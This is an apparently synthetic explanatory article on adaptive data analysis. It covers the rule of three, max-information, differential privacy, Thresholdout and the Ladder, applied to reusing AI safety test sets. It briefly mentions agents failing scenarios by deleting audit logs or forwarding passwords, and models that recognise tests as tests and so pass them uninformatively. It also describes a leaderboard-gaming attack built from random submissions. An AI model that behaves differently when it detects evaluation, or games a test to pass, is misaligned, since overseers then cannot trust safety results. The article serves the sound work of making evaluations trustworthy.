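# Adaptive data analysis and test-set reuse as a model for exhausted AI safety tests

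## Safety tests, fixes and the problem of reusing a test

A safety test of an AI system is a fixed set of scenarios on which people or software score the system's behaviour as acceptable or as a failure. Developers use these tests both to judge a system and to find what to fix, but fixing a system based on a test can make the test's later results unreliable. Adaptive data analysis, a branch of statistics that took shape around 2014, studies the general problem of how far researchers can trust conclusions from a data set when earlier results from the same data have influenced their later analysis.

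Suppose a developer has built an agent, meaning a language model that can run commands, read files and send messages by itself. The developer tests it on 300 scenarios, each giving it a chance to do something harmful, such as deleting an audit log or forwarding a password. It fails 12. The developer reads those 12 transcripts, trains the model further and runs the same 300 scenarios again, and it fails 5. After another change it fails 2. After a third it fails none, and the developer announces that it passed. A round of fixing is one cycle of testing the system, learning from the result, changing the system and testing it again. A clean result is a run without failures.

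The case is invented, but its size is typical of real safety tests. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely agents act when evidence is missing, has 300 pairs of tasks. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) audited eight widely used suites, including three collections of harmful requests: StrongREJECT (313 prompts), HarmBench (400) and AdvBench (520).

### What a first clean result supports

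The 300 scenarios matter only as a sample of something larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. The US standards agency NIST (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, builds the same idea into its vocabulary: "benchmark accuracy" is performance on the items in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar items. For a safety test the quantity of interest is the population failure rate, the share of failures the system would show over all the scenarios that the test samples. (Those may still differ from the scenarios the system meets in use, a gap called distribution shift.)

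A clean result on a first run puts a ceiling on that rate, and the argument takes only a few lines. Freeze the system, so that nobody changes it any more, and call its population failure rate p. Now draw n scenarios at random. The system passes any one of them with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent of one another, the probability of passing all n is the product of n such factors:

(1 − p)^n

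For n = 300, the probability of a clean run is 74% when p is 0.1%, 22% when p is 0.5%, 4.9% when p is 1% and about 0.2% when p is 2%. An upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run has a 5% chance, which is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is close to 3/n. With 300 scenarios, the exact limit is 0.99% and the approximation gives 1%.

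This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for physicians in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), using published series of keyhole operations in which no major vascular injury had cost a patient a limb or a life. The upper limit on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. Kaur calculates that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts leaves an upper limit of 0.57%, and that ruling out a rate of 0.1% at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 prompts.

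The ceiling is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would turn up less than one time in twenty. How probable a low rate is after a clean run also depends on what people knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this for a new contrast agent used in radiology, with no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%. If one assumes beforehand that the new agent probably resembles the old one, which harmed about 15 patients in 10,000, the corresponding 95% point falls to 0.11%. Prior knowledge can also suggest a higher rate. A developer who has just watched an earlier version fail 12 of 300 scenarios has little reason to be optimistic at the outset about the next one.

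The scenarios must also be independent of one another, but in real tests they often aren't. Test developers write many scenarios from a few templates, and a system that passes one variant tends to pass the others. Kaur applies the standard survey correction. With ten scenarios per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, it divides the nominal count by 1.9. The hypothetical 300-scenario test would then carry roughly as much information as 158 independent scenarios, and the ceiling would be nearer 1.9% than 1%. Kaur treats such substitutions as a first-order approximation.

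A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, as Kaur recounts it, reported 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five sampled responses per prompt. For one of the four, only about half of the responses went wrong. The rule of three still holds if each scenario is run once, since p then averages over both the choice of scenario and the model's own variability, but a pass on one scenario can be luck. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled each prompt three times and found no failure in 81.7% of prompt–model pairs, although the average failure rate was about 14.4%. The paper cautions against reading such shallow samples as failure probabilities.

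### Why the system has to be independent of the test

The derivation assumes that p is a fixed number and that only the scenarios are left to chance. This is reasonable if nothing about the test influenced the system, for example because the system was finished before anyone looked at the test. Machine learning relies on the same condition whenever a researcher uses a holdout, which is data kept out of training and used only to judge the result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states that the estimate is valid because the predictor is independent of the holdout, and that in practice people rarely use a holdout only once.

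If the agent that failed 12 of 300 scenarios has a population failure rate of 4%, a frozen system with the same rate would pass all 300 new scenarios about five times in a million. But if the developer fixes only the agent's behaviour in the 12 failed scenarios, and its behaviour is otherwise stable, it will certainly pass when the original 300 are run again. Its population failure rate would hardly have changed, and a new set of 300 scenarios would again produce about 12 failures. The formula (1 − p)^n no longer gives the chance of a clean run, because the system now depends on the scenarios used to test it.

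At the other extreme, the 12 failures share one cause. Perhaps the agent treats any instruction inside an email as an order from its owner, and the retraining removes that habit. The second run is again clean, but this time the population failure rate has fallen substantially. The two developers have identical test reports, so a reader who sees only the clean result cannot tell which agent produced it. The rule of three does not help, because neither agent meets its conditions.

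A safety evaluation can become dependent on its test set without any retraining. Meiklejohn's *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* describes a holdout as "a promise about unavailable information" and counts thresholds and exclusions among the choices that the final evidence must not have shaped. A developer breaks this rule by dropping four scenarios as unfair after seeing the failures, or by loosening the scoring instructions until a borderline transcript counts as acceptable. Both changes reduce the count of failures without changing the model.

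### Many tries, leakage and training on the items

Three different troubles go under the name of overfitting to a test, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest problem is that a system can pass by luck if it gets many tries. A system with a true failure rate of 1% passes a fresh set of 300 scenarios 4.9% of the time. Over 14 fresh sets, it has about an even chance of at least one clean result, even if nobody changes or learns anything. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls the cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until some colour comes out significant. A developer who tests many versions of a model and reports the best result benefits from luck in the same way. Rerunning only the failed scenarios can also mislead. If the agent fails each of its 12 bad scenarios only half the time, about six will pass on a rerun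 without any repair. As Dwork and colleagues point out, correcting for multiple tries is easy when the full list of tested systems is known and was settled independently of the holdout. The analyst then divides the permitted 5% error among the tries and accepts a looser ceiling on the failure rate.

Leakage is the dependence described above, in which test results shape the system that the developer tests next. The list of systems to test is therefore not fixed in advance. The agent built in the third round depends on what happened in the second, and with a different draw of 300 scenarios the developer would have built a different agent. Counting only the four runs that took place understates how many systems could have been tested. Hardt locates the harm at "the moment a team modifies their model based on a previously observed holdout score", since from then on the score may keep rising while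 the true performance does not. A developer acting in good faith who has never seen a single scenario can cause leakage by keeping the changes that lowered the failure count and discarding the others.

Training on the items, also called contamination, means that the test scenarios, or close copies, have entered the system's training data. This can happen by accident, when text collected from the web includes a public test. It can also happen before the first run, which makes even a clean first result worthless. The usual defence is to keep the test secret. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the programme NIST announced on July 27, 2026 scores models on sequestered data, which their developers cannot see. Sequestering the data blocks contamination but not leakage if a developer may submit a model, read the score, adjust the model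 and submit again.

A fresh test uses new scenarios from the same population that have never guided a fix. It removes leakage and contamination, provided the scenarios are really new, but it doesn't solve the problem of many tries, because a mediocre system that takes enough fresh tests will eventually pass one. In practice the three problems occur together. The developer in the example who trains on the 12 failed transcripts is both leaking results and training on test items, and will then rerun the test until the system passes.

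### How much the developer learns in each round

How much leakage weakens a test depends on which of three feedback levels the developer gets. At the first level, the developer learns only pass or fail, so a round of fixing has two possible messages. At the second, the developer learns the number of failures, which for 300 scenarios gives 301 possible messages. At the third, the developer learns which scenarios failed. There is then one possible message for each subset of the 300 scenarios, or 2^300 in total, a number with 91 digits.

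These kinds of feedback differ in what they let a developer do. A developer can repair exactly the 12 failures only if they can identify them. With only the number of failures, a developer can still compare two versions of the agent and keep the better one, which over many rounds fits the agent to the particular 300 scenarios. With only pass or fail, a developer has little to guide these choices until the result changes. An engineer can't diagnose a problem from a bare "fail", but can learn a good deal from a transcript of the agent forwarding a password, including the agent's stated reasons if it wrote any down. Developers who use a safety test to find things to fix will therefore normally want the most detailed feedback, which also does the most damage to the test as a measurement.

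### When silence stops being evidence

The worry about repeated fixing can now be put as an argument. A clean result counts in favour of a system only to the extent that an unsafe system would have been less likely to produce it. For frozen systems that difference is real: one with a failure rate of 1% passes 300 scenarios 4.9% of the time and one with 0.5% passes 22% of the time, so a clean run shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 4.5 towards the safer. Suppose instead that the developer will go on fixing whatever fails until nothing fails. Then the final run is clean in either case, the factor is 1, and the silence at the end carries no information about which system one has. Kaur makes the equivalent point about red teaming, the deliberate search for harmful outputs: a search that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models has no evidential weight when it fails.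 (A model that recognises a test as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, can produce an uninformative silence by another route.)

This is the worst case, and it assumes that repairs teach the system nothing beyond the scenarios that prompted them. Many repairs surely teach it more. The record of earlier runs is also informative, since an agent that needed one small change differs from one that needed thirty. Writing a fresh test for every run would have required the developer in the example to produce 1,200 scenarios instead of 300, and about 12,000 to exclude failure rates of 0.1%. Developers therefore have good reason to reuse a test if the loss is tolerable.

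A test is exhausted when people have reused it so much that a clean result no longer supports the limit on the failure rate that a first clean result would. The derivation of the rule of three no longer holds after the first fix, but the 1% figure is not necessarily wrong from then on. An argument that allows for dependence might still support a limit close to 1% after one round of fixing, and a looser limit after several. How many rounds can the same 300-scenario test go through before it is exhausted, and how does that number depend on the feedback level and the kind of repair the developer makes?

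## What can be guaranteed when a test is reused

Adaptive reuse means reusing a test on systems that the test's earlier results helped to shape. Most guarantees for it extend the easy case, in which the list of systems is fixed in advance.

### A list of systems fixed in advance

For one frozen system, the failure rate on the test is an average of n independent scores, each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such an average strays from its expected value. The chance that the test failure rate differs from the population failure rate by more than α, in either direction, is at most

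2 × exp(−2α²n)

For k systems, we also use the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply it to entries in a machine learning competition. The chance that the test misjudges any of the k entries by more than α is at most 2k × exp(−2α²n). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln(40k) / (2α²). To judge every system to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 740 scenarios for one system, 1,200 for ten and 1,660 for a hundred. The test size grows with the logarithm of k, so each tenfold increase in k adds about 460 scenarios.

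The same step works for results with no failures. The chance that any system on a list of k passes all n scenarios despite a population failure rate of p or more is at most k × (1 − p)^n. The rule-of-three ceiling on the failure rate therefore rises from 3/n to (3 + ln k)/n. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, testing twenty systems doubles the ceiling.

### Counting the systems the developer could have built

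When a test is reused adaptively, the developer doesn't choose all the systems in advance, so there is no fixed list to which the union bound can be applied. Dwork and colleagues get around this by listing every system the developer could have built.

Think of the developer's method as a rule that turns each possible message from the test into a next system. If the test can send N different messages, the rule leads to at most N systems. None of them depends on which scenarios people happened to draw, since one could in principle work out the whole list beforehand by asking, for each message, what the developer would do on receiving it. Call a draw of scenarios misleading for a system if, say, the system has a population failure rate above p and passes anyway. For each system on the list, a random draw is misleading with probability at most β. The system that the developer really builds is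 on the list, so the draw can mislead about it only if it misleads about at least one listed system. By the union bound this happens with probability at most

N × β

The proof also covers a developer who makes random choices or uses ideas from elsewhere, provided these don't come from the test, because the argument holds for each possible outcome of the random choices and therefore on average. With β = (1 − p)^n, the ceiling after a clean result is about (3 + ln N)/n.

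The description length, log₂ N, is the number of bits needed to write down everything the developer has learned from the test. Over several rounds of fixing, the numbers of possible messages multiply, so the bits add. Each bit raises the ceiling on the failure rate by 0.69/n, a little under a quarter of the 3/n ceiling after a first clean result. A failure count takes up to log₂(n + 1) bits per round. A list that identifies the failed scenarios only by number takes up to n bits, after which the theorem excludes only failure rates above one half. If the developer also reads the scenarios, there are so many possible messages that counting them no longer limits the failure rate.

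The theorem gives a surprisingly low ceiling when the developer learns only whether each system passed or failed, and stops at the first pass. The developer can reach the fifth attempt only after four failures, so the fifth system was determined before testing began, as was every other. After r attempts the list therefore holds r systems rather than 2^r, and the ceiling is (3 + ln r)/n, the same as if the developer had fixed the list in advance.

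SparseValidate, a procedure that Dwork and colleagues build on the same idea, extends this to long sequences of questions. The analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether the failure rate there is more than 2 points above the rate on the analyst's own data. The procedure stops after a set number of questions or after B "yes" answers, called alarms. If alarms are rare, there are few possible histories, because each is determined by when its alarms came. Before the hundredth question, 99 unrestricted yes-or-no answers could have come in about 6 × 10^29 patterns. With at most three alarms, there are only 161,800 patterns, and ln N falls from 69 to 12.

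### Max-information

Counting messages is crude, since a long message may reveal little about the test. Dwork and colleagues therefore define a quantity that measures what a message reveals, whatever its length. The max-information between a test S and an answer Y is the smallest number of bits b such that, for every possible test s and every answer y,

Pr[S = s | Y = y] ≤ 2^b × Pr[S = s]

If the max-information between the test and the answers is at most b bits, no answer makes any particular test more than 2^b times as probable as it was beforehand. If b is 0, the answers carry no information about which scenarios are in the test. A relaxed version, approximate max-information, allows exceptions with a small total probability β′. Under this version, if a misleading event would have probability β for a system independent of the test, it has probability at most 2^b × β + β′ for a system that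 depends on the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that a message with N possible values has approximate max-information of at most log₂(N/β′), which gives a slightly weaker form of the counting theorem.

Max-information is deliberately a worst-case measure. Mutual information, the more familiar measure, averages over messages, so it can be low even when a rare message reveals everything. Suppose an event has a probability of about one in a million (2^−20) when the system is independent of the test. One bit of max-information can raise that probability to two in a million, while one bit of mutual information can raise it to 2.5%, by the formula that Dwork and colleagues give.

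Max-information also adds up over successive procedures, even when earlier answers determine which procedure comes next, and processing the answers afterwards doesn't increase it. An organisation could give its developers only pass/fail results from one procedure and noisy scores from another, then add the max-information of the two to get the total.

### Differential privacy

Blurred scores are the other main route to a guarantee. Their theory comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any individual. Here the scenarios take the place of the people. Let M be a randomised procedure that reads a test and gives answers. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two tests S and S′ that differ in one scenario, and for every set E of possible outputs,

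Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

With ε = 0.1, replacing one scenario makes no output more than about 10.5% more likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ.

An exact failure count does not meet this definition. If the system fails 7 of 1,000 scenarios, and someone swaps a failed scenario for one it passes, the answer "7" goes from certain to impossible. The procedure can fix this by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^(1/b) per unit on each side of its peak. Changing the true count by one shifts the curve by one unit, so the density at any point changes by at most that factor. Choosing b = 1/ε therefore gives ε-differential privacy. For ε = 0.1 the noise is typically about 10 failures, which is 1 percentage point on a test of 1,000. That is accurate enough for a developer to tell whether a failure rate is nearer 5% or 10%, but not to tell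 reliably whether the system had 0 failures or 7.

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) sums up the link to overfitting as "stable algorithms cannot overfit". The basic argument is short, and Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, credit the observation to Frank McSherry. Take one scenario x out of the test and put a fresh scenario in its place. The developer works only from the private answers, so the probability of building any given system hardly changes. A system built from the altered test has had no contact with x, and its average chance of failing on x is simply the population failure rate. The average chance that a system built from the original test fails on x is the failure rate on the test. The definition ties these two chances together, so on average

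population failure rate ≤ e^ε × test failure rate + δ

A guarantee that holds only on average is too weak for safety, since a procedure could be right on average and badly wrong one time in ten. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, use a thought experiment to get a stronger one. Suppose a private procedure let an analyst arrive at a badly overfitted system once in a thousand runs. A monitor who knows the true population watches about a thousand independent runs, each on its own test, and picks out the worst system. The monitor learns about the tests only through private answers, so the monitor's choice is private too. Yet the monitor would usually find an overfitted system, which contradicts the average guarantee. They use this argument to prove a "transfer theorem", which states that if a procedure is differentially private and its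 answers are close to the true results on the test, then with high probability its answers are also close to the truth about the population.

Jung and colleagues reach the theorem by a different thought experiment, which gives better constants. They imagine that, once all the answers are out, someone redraws the test from among the tests that could have produced those answers. The answers must still be accurate on the redrawn test, so they must lie close to the average over such tests. Differential privacy keeps that average close to the population value. If the answers are within α of the test results except with probability β, then for any positive c and d the error against the population exceeds

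α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

with probability at most β/c + δ/d.

Researchers had linked stability to generalisation long before differential privacy, but the older notions of stability broke down under repeated use. Differential privacy survives it for two reasons. Any computation on private answers is still private, whatever the developer does with them, so nobody has to model how engineers think. And privacy degrades predictably when procedures follow one another. In the simplest count, the ε values add. A sharper theorem, which Dwork and colleagues use, gives k procedures with the same ε a combined value of

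√(2k ln(1/δ′)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

at the cost of a further small failure probability δ′. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.001 each, simple addition gives 10, which is useless as a guarantee. With δ′ at one in a million, the sharper formula gives 0.54. The losses behave like the steps of a random walk, some up and some down, and their total grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Differential privacy and short description length do not imply each other. A single bit reporting whether scenario 17 failed is very short but not private, and ten thousand noisy scores may be private despite their length. Max-information covers both kinds of guarantee. A differentially private procedure with ε = 0.01 on a test of 1,000 scenarios has approximate max-information of about 0.8 bits, allowing a 1% probability of exceptions. The chance of a misleading result is therefore less than twice what it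 would be on a fresh test, plus 1 percentage point.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, is an algorithm of about ten lines that uses differential privacy. It needs a training set, which the developer may study without restriction, and a sealed holdout, which only the algorithm reads. For a safety test, the training set could be practice scenarios drawn from the same population as the holdout. The algorithm has three settings, a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The developer asks for the failure rate of each version of the system, and the algorithm proceeds as follows.

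1. Before any question, it adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T to get a working threshold.
2. When a question arrives, it checks the budget. If B is below 1, it returns no answer.
3. Otherwise it computes the system's failure rate on the practice scenarios and on the sealed ones, and draws fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ for the comparison.
4. If the two rates differ by no more than the working threshold plus this noise, it returns the practice rate.
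5. If they differ by more, it returns the sealed rate with Laplace noise of scale σ added, lowers B by one and draws new noise for the working threshold.

Suppose the threshold T is 4 percentage points, and the system fails 2% of the practice scenarios and 3% of the sealed ones. Ignoring the noise, the answer is 2%. The developer already knew that figure, so they learn only one bit, that the sealed rate is close to it. A later version fails 1% of the practice scenarios and 8% of the sealed ones. Now the answer might be 8.3%, which is the sealed rate plus noise, and it uses one unit of the budget. The noise in the comparison matters as much as the noise in the answer. Without it, when the gap is right at the threshold, a single sealed scenario could determine which of the two answers the developer gets.

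Dwork and colleagues prove that if T = 3α/4 and σ = α/(96 ln(4k/β)), then with probability at least 1 − β every answer to k adaptively chosen questions is within α of the population value. The guarantee holds for as long as fewer than B of the questions have had a practice rate that was off by more than α/2. The sealed set must contain on the order of

(ln(k/β) / α²) × min{ B, √(B ln(ln(k/β)/α)) }

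scenarios. The factor before the multiplication sign is what k systems fixed in advance would need, so adaptivity itself costs only the second factor, which depends on the budget and barely on k. The number of questions may grow exponentially with the size of the test, while B must stay below roughly its square. This is the sense in which Hardt writes that the number of uses grows roughly as the square of the number of data points.

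Because its constants are large, the explicit version of the bound requires about 14 million sealed scenarios for an error of 10 points, 95% confidence, 100 questions and a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. In simulations with a holdout of 10,000 records, they set T to 0.04 and used much less noise than the proof requires, and the algorithm prevented overfitting where an ordinary holdout did not. The simulations covered only one kind of analyst on synthetic data, and the theorem's guarantee does not extend to their settings.

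When the budget B runs out, Thresholdout stops answering, but its earlier answers keep their guarantee. An organisation that resets B and continues with the same scenarios has in effect chosen a larger B from the start, so it needs a correspondingly larger test. It can instead draw fresh sealed scenarios.

How quickly the budget runs out depends on how much the repairs overfit, rather than on how many questions the developer asks. If a repair removes the cause of the failures, the practice rate and the sealed rate fall together, and the developer can go on almost indefinitely. If the developer patches the practice scenarios one by one, the practice rate drops to zero while the sealed rate stays where it was, and each round can use up a unit of the budget. The algorithm measures only to within α, however, and α shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Confirming a failure rate below 1% requires an α well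 below one percentage point, which takes far more than the 300 scenarios that suffice for a first clean result.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt observe that a competition's leaderboard only has to show the best score so far, so the organiser does not have to score every entry accurately. In their Ladder algorithm, the organiser chooses a step size η and compares each new entry's error rate with the current best. If the new error rate is lower by more than η, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old best, and the entrant learns only that the new entry was no clear improvement.

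With η at 1 percentage point and a best error rate of 4%, an entry at 3.4% leaves the leaderboard at 4%, while an entry at 2.6% moves it to 3%. Entrants cannot climb by collecting tiny gains that come from the particular test items, because the leaderboard does not show gains that small.

The proof bounds the number of different histories the board can display. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the board can change at most about 1/η times. Its whole history can be recorded by noting when each change came and what the new value was, which for k entries takes at most (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits. The counting theorem then implies that, with the best choice of η, the displayed score stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best. Doubling the number of entries hardly changes this bound. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k/n), even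 for entries fixed in advance.

The Ladder's main weakness for safety tests is that its error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios, 100 submissions and a step size η of 10 percentage points, which is close to the best choice, the bound in the proof allows an error of about 33 percentage points. The Ladder also reports the score of the best version so far, not the current one, so a developer whose latest change made the agent slightly worse would see the same number as one whose change had no effect.

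### How fast the required test grows

The table shows how many scenarios each approach needs to keep k answers within α of the truth, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors.

| How the test is used | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| k systems fixed in advance, exact answers | log k / α² |
| Adaptive, fresh scenarios for every question | k / α² |
| Adaptive, one test, exact answers | k / α² |
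| Adaptive in r rounds, one test | r log k / α² |
| Adaptive, noisy answers (Bassily and colleagues) | √k / α² |
| Adaptive, layered noisy answers (Gribelyuk and colleagues) | √k / α + 1/α² |
| Adaptive, best score only (Blum and Hardt) | log k / α³ |

The baseline is data splitting, which gives each question its own fresh block of scenarios. Exact answers from a single reused test have no better guarantee, because an analyst can use about α²n of them to construct a question on which the test is wrong by α. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the paper that opened the field, showed that with noisy answers the required test size n grows with √k instead of k, where k is the number of questions. Bassily and colleagues improved the dependence on α to the form in the table. To derive their formula, suppose each of the k answers has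 noise of size σ, which gives a total ε of roughly √k/(nσ). The overfitting gap, which is the difference between the score on the reused test and the score on the population, stays near α only if ε is no larger than α. The noise σ must also be no larger than α, or the noise itself would make the answers too inaccurate. Setting both ε and σ equal to α gives n = √k/α².

*Preserving Statistical Validity* also includes a method whose data requirement depends on r, the number of adaptive rounds. A round is a batch of questions that the analyst chooses before seeing any of their answers. A developer who compares 50 variants side by side in each of four rounds asks 200 questions, but r is only 4. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) notes that, with exact answers, going from one round to two can already make the amount of data needed grow with k instead of log k. It develops a way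 to bound the number of rounds by inspecting an analysis's code before anyone runs it.

Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the latest improvement in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. They start by noting that a good estimate for the population need not be a good estimate of the average on the test. Their procedure splits the data into blocks and answers from the lowest block, whose data points have adjustable weights. Each higher block checks the one below it, and the procedure corrects the weights when the two disagree. Corrections become rarer towards the top, so the upper blocks reveal little about their data and remain reliable. The result matches the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, and they report verifying it in Lean, a proof-checking program. When k is below about 1/α², which is 400 questions at an error of 5 points,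 answering all of them takes as much data as answering one, up to factors that are powers of logarithms. For a test of a few hundred items, those factors could cancel the gain.

The constants in these bounds determine which method gives the better guarantee at realistic sample sizes. Jung and colleagues say this literature has had little effect on practice because the earlier bounds improve on plain data splitting only for enormous data sets. Their theorem lowers the crossover considerably. For an error of 10 points at 95% confidence, their formula for Gaussian noise starts to improve on splitting, as bounded by Hoeffding's inequality, at about 300 questions and 140,000 data points. A safety team with a few hundred scenarios and a dozen rounds of fixing is far below that point. Under the proven bounds, the team would get a better guarantee by writing fresh scenarios for each round than by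 adding noise to its scores, and a better one still by releasing only "pass" or "fail", if it can accept that restriction.

Noise still does more than make proofs work. In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) show that a sufficiently powerful analyst can force any procedure without randomness to fail after roughly n questions, while randomised procedures can support about n². Reporting exact failure counts involves no randomness, so the limit of roughly n questions applies to it.

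### What the guarantees assume

All these bounds assume the scenarios are independent draws from one population. Dwork and colleagues prove the counting theorem for any distribution over data sets, so it depends less on independence. But it multiplies the error probability of a first run, including any extra error from scenarios written to shared templates. The population must also stay the same. If the developer replaces part of the test with scenarios of a new kind after round three, the bounds don't establish how results on the old mixture carry over to the new one.

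The privacy argument also requires that the developer have no access to the test except through the private answers. Whatever engineers do with those answers remains private, but the privacy budget does not account for even a single direct look at the sealed scenarios. In practice information about a test gets out in many ways, such as when an engineer moves from the evaluation team to the training team or a company publishes ten sample scenarios in a paper. Everyone who uses a shared test draws on the same budget, even if they work in separate teams, and Bassily and colleagues note that adaptivity is essentially unavoidable when successive research groups publish on overlapping data.

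When these conditions are met, the theorems hold regardless of the developer's skill or honesty. They cover even the most damaging possible sequence of questions, which is one reason the numbers are so large. Jung and colleagues suggest that real analysts may overfit less than this worst case because their questions depend less on chance features of the sample. But the guarantees don't cover a developer who reads the failed transcripts and trains on them, even if that developer never meant to exploit the test.

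## How reuse can make a test misleading

Researchers have constructed cases in which reusing data badly misleads the analyst. The simplest case requires only an ordinary statistics package and a habit many analysts have.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated an outcome and many possible explanatory variables, none of which had any real relationship to the outcome. He fitted a regression, which estimates how much each variable contributes to the outcome, then fitted a second one using only the variables whose contributions looked statistically significant. According to Dwork and colleagues, the second regression falsely showed significant relationships.

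If an analyst has 100 data points and regresses an outcome on 50 variables that are unrelated to it, the regression will explain about half of the variation by chance. The F-statistic, which compares the fit with what chance would produce, will be near 1, so an analyst who stopped there would correctly conclude that the variables don't predict the outcome. But about 12 of the 50 will pass a lenient test at the 25% level, because a quarter of useless variables do on average. The analyst drops the rest and runs the regression again on the same data. A useless variable that has already passed at 25% has a one in five chance of passing at 5%, instead of one in twenty. Dropping the weakest variables also lowers the regression's estimate of the random variation. If the variables are uncorrelated with one another, this raises the chance to more than one in three and brings the second F-statistic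 to about 4. According to a standard table, the probability of getting a value that high by chance is well under 1%, but the table assumes that the analyst chose the 12 variables before seeing the data.

### Ten thousand meaningless attributes

A holdout is supposed to prevent this, and Dwork and colleagues tested whether it does when the analyst is fairly careful. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the records into a training set and a holdout of 10,000 each.

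In the experiment, the analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training set and checks each one on the holdout. An attribute survives only if the two correlations have the same sign and each is at least one standard deviation from zero. The analyst then takes the k surviving attributes with the strongest training correlations and builds a classifier in which each one votes on the label. With k = 500, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, but did no better than guessing on fresh data from the same source. These are averages over 100 runs, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point.

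The 63% can be derived as follows. A useless attribute's correlation is at least one standard deviation from zero 31.7% of the time, so about 10% of attributes pass that threshold on both the training and holdout sets. Half of these have matching signs, which leaves about 503 survivors out of 10,000. A survivor's holdout correlation is about 1.5 standard deviations on average, or 0.015. One attribute with such a correlation is useless in practice, but 500 of them voting together are right on the holdout about 63% of the time. Although each check was sensible by itself, it was an error to use the holdout both to choose the attributes and to score the classifier built from them.

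Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap, standard methods that re-split or resample the data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still be validating on data already used for the selection. When they ran the same analysis through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy, the tolerance they had set.

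In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real connection to the label, each shifted by 0.06 standard deviations in the label's direction. The best possible classifier uses exactly those 20 and is right about 61% of the time. The ordinary holdout had therefore reported a higher accuracy on pure noise than any classifier could truly achieve on this data. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, and its reported accuracy was valid.

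### Winning with random answers

Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a competition that works without looking at the data. Entrants submit lists of answers and receive a score based on a hidden key of n yes/no labels. The attacker submits k lists of coin flips, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits a final list containing the kept lists' majority answer for each item.

The final list scores well above 50% on the leaderboard. On a test of n items, a random list matches half of the key on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). About half of the lists score above 50% and are kept. Their scores exceed 50% by 0.8 standard deviations on average, or 0.4/√n, so a kept list is right on any single item with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n.

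About k/2 lists survive. On a given item the right answer receives, on average, (k/2) × 0.8/√n more votes than the wrong one. The margin also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of √(k/2). Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation gives

0.56 × √(k/n)

The average margin grows in proportion to k and the random variation only in proportion to √k, so the square root of k remains. For small values of this ratio, the normal curve turns it into an accuracy of

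1/2 + 0.23 × √(k/n)

Suppose an attacker submits 400 random lists of guesses to a leaderboard with 4,000 labels and keeps the 200 or so that score above 50%. One list's score has a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points, and the kept lists beat 50% by about 0.63 points on average. Their majority vote scores about 57.1%. That is nine standard deviations above chance for a list fixed in advance, so it would pass any conventional significance test, although it does no better than chance on items outside the leaderboard. With 300 labels, 30 random lists produce the same false gain of 7 points, and 300 lists raise the score to about 71%. Doubling a small gain takes four times as many submissions.

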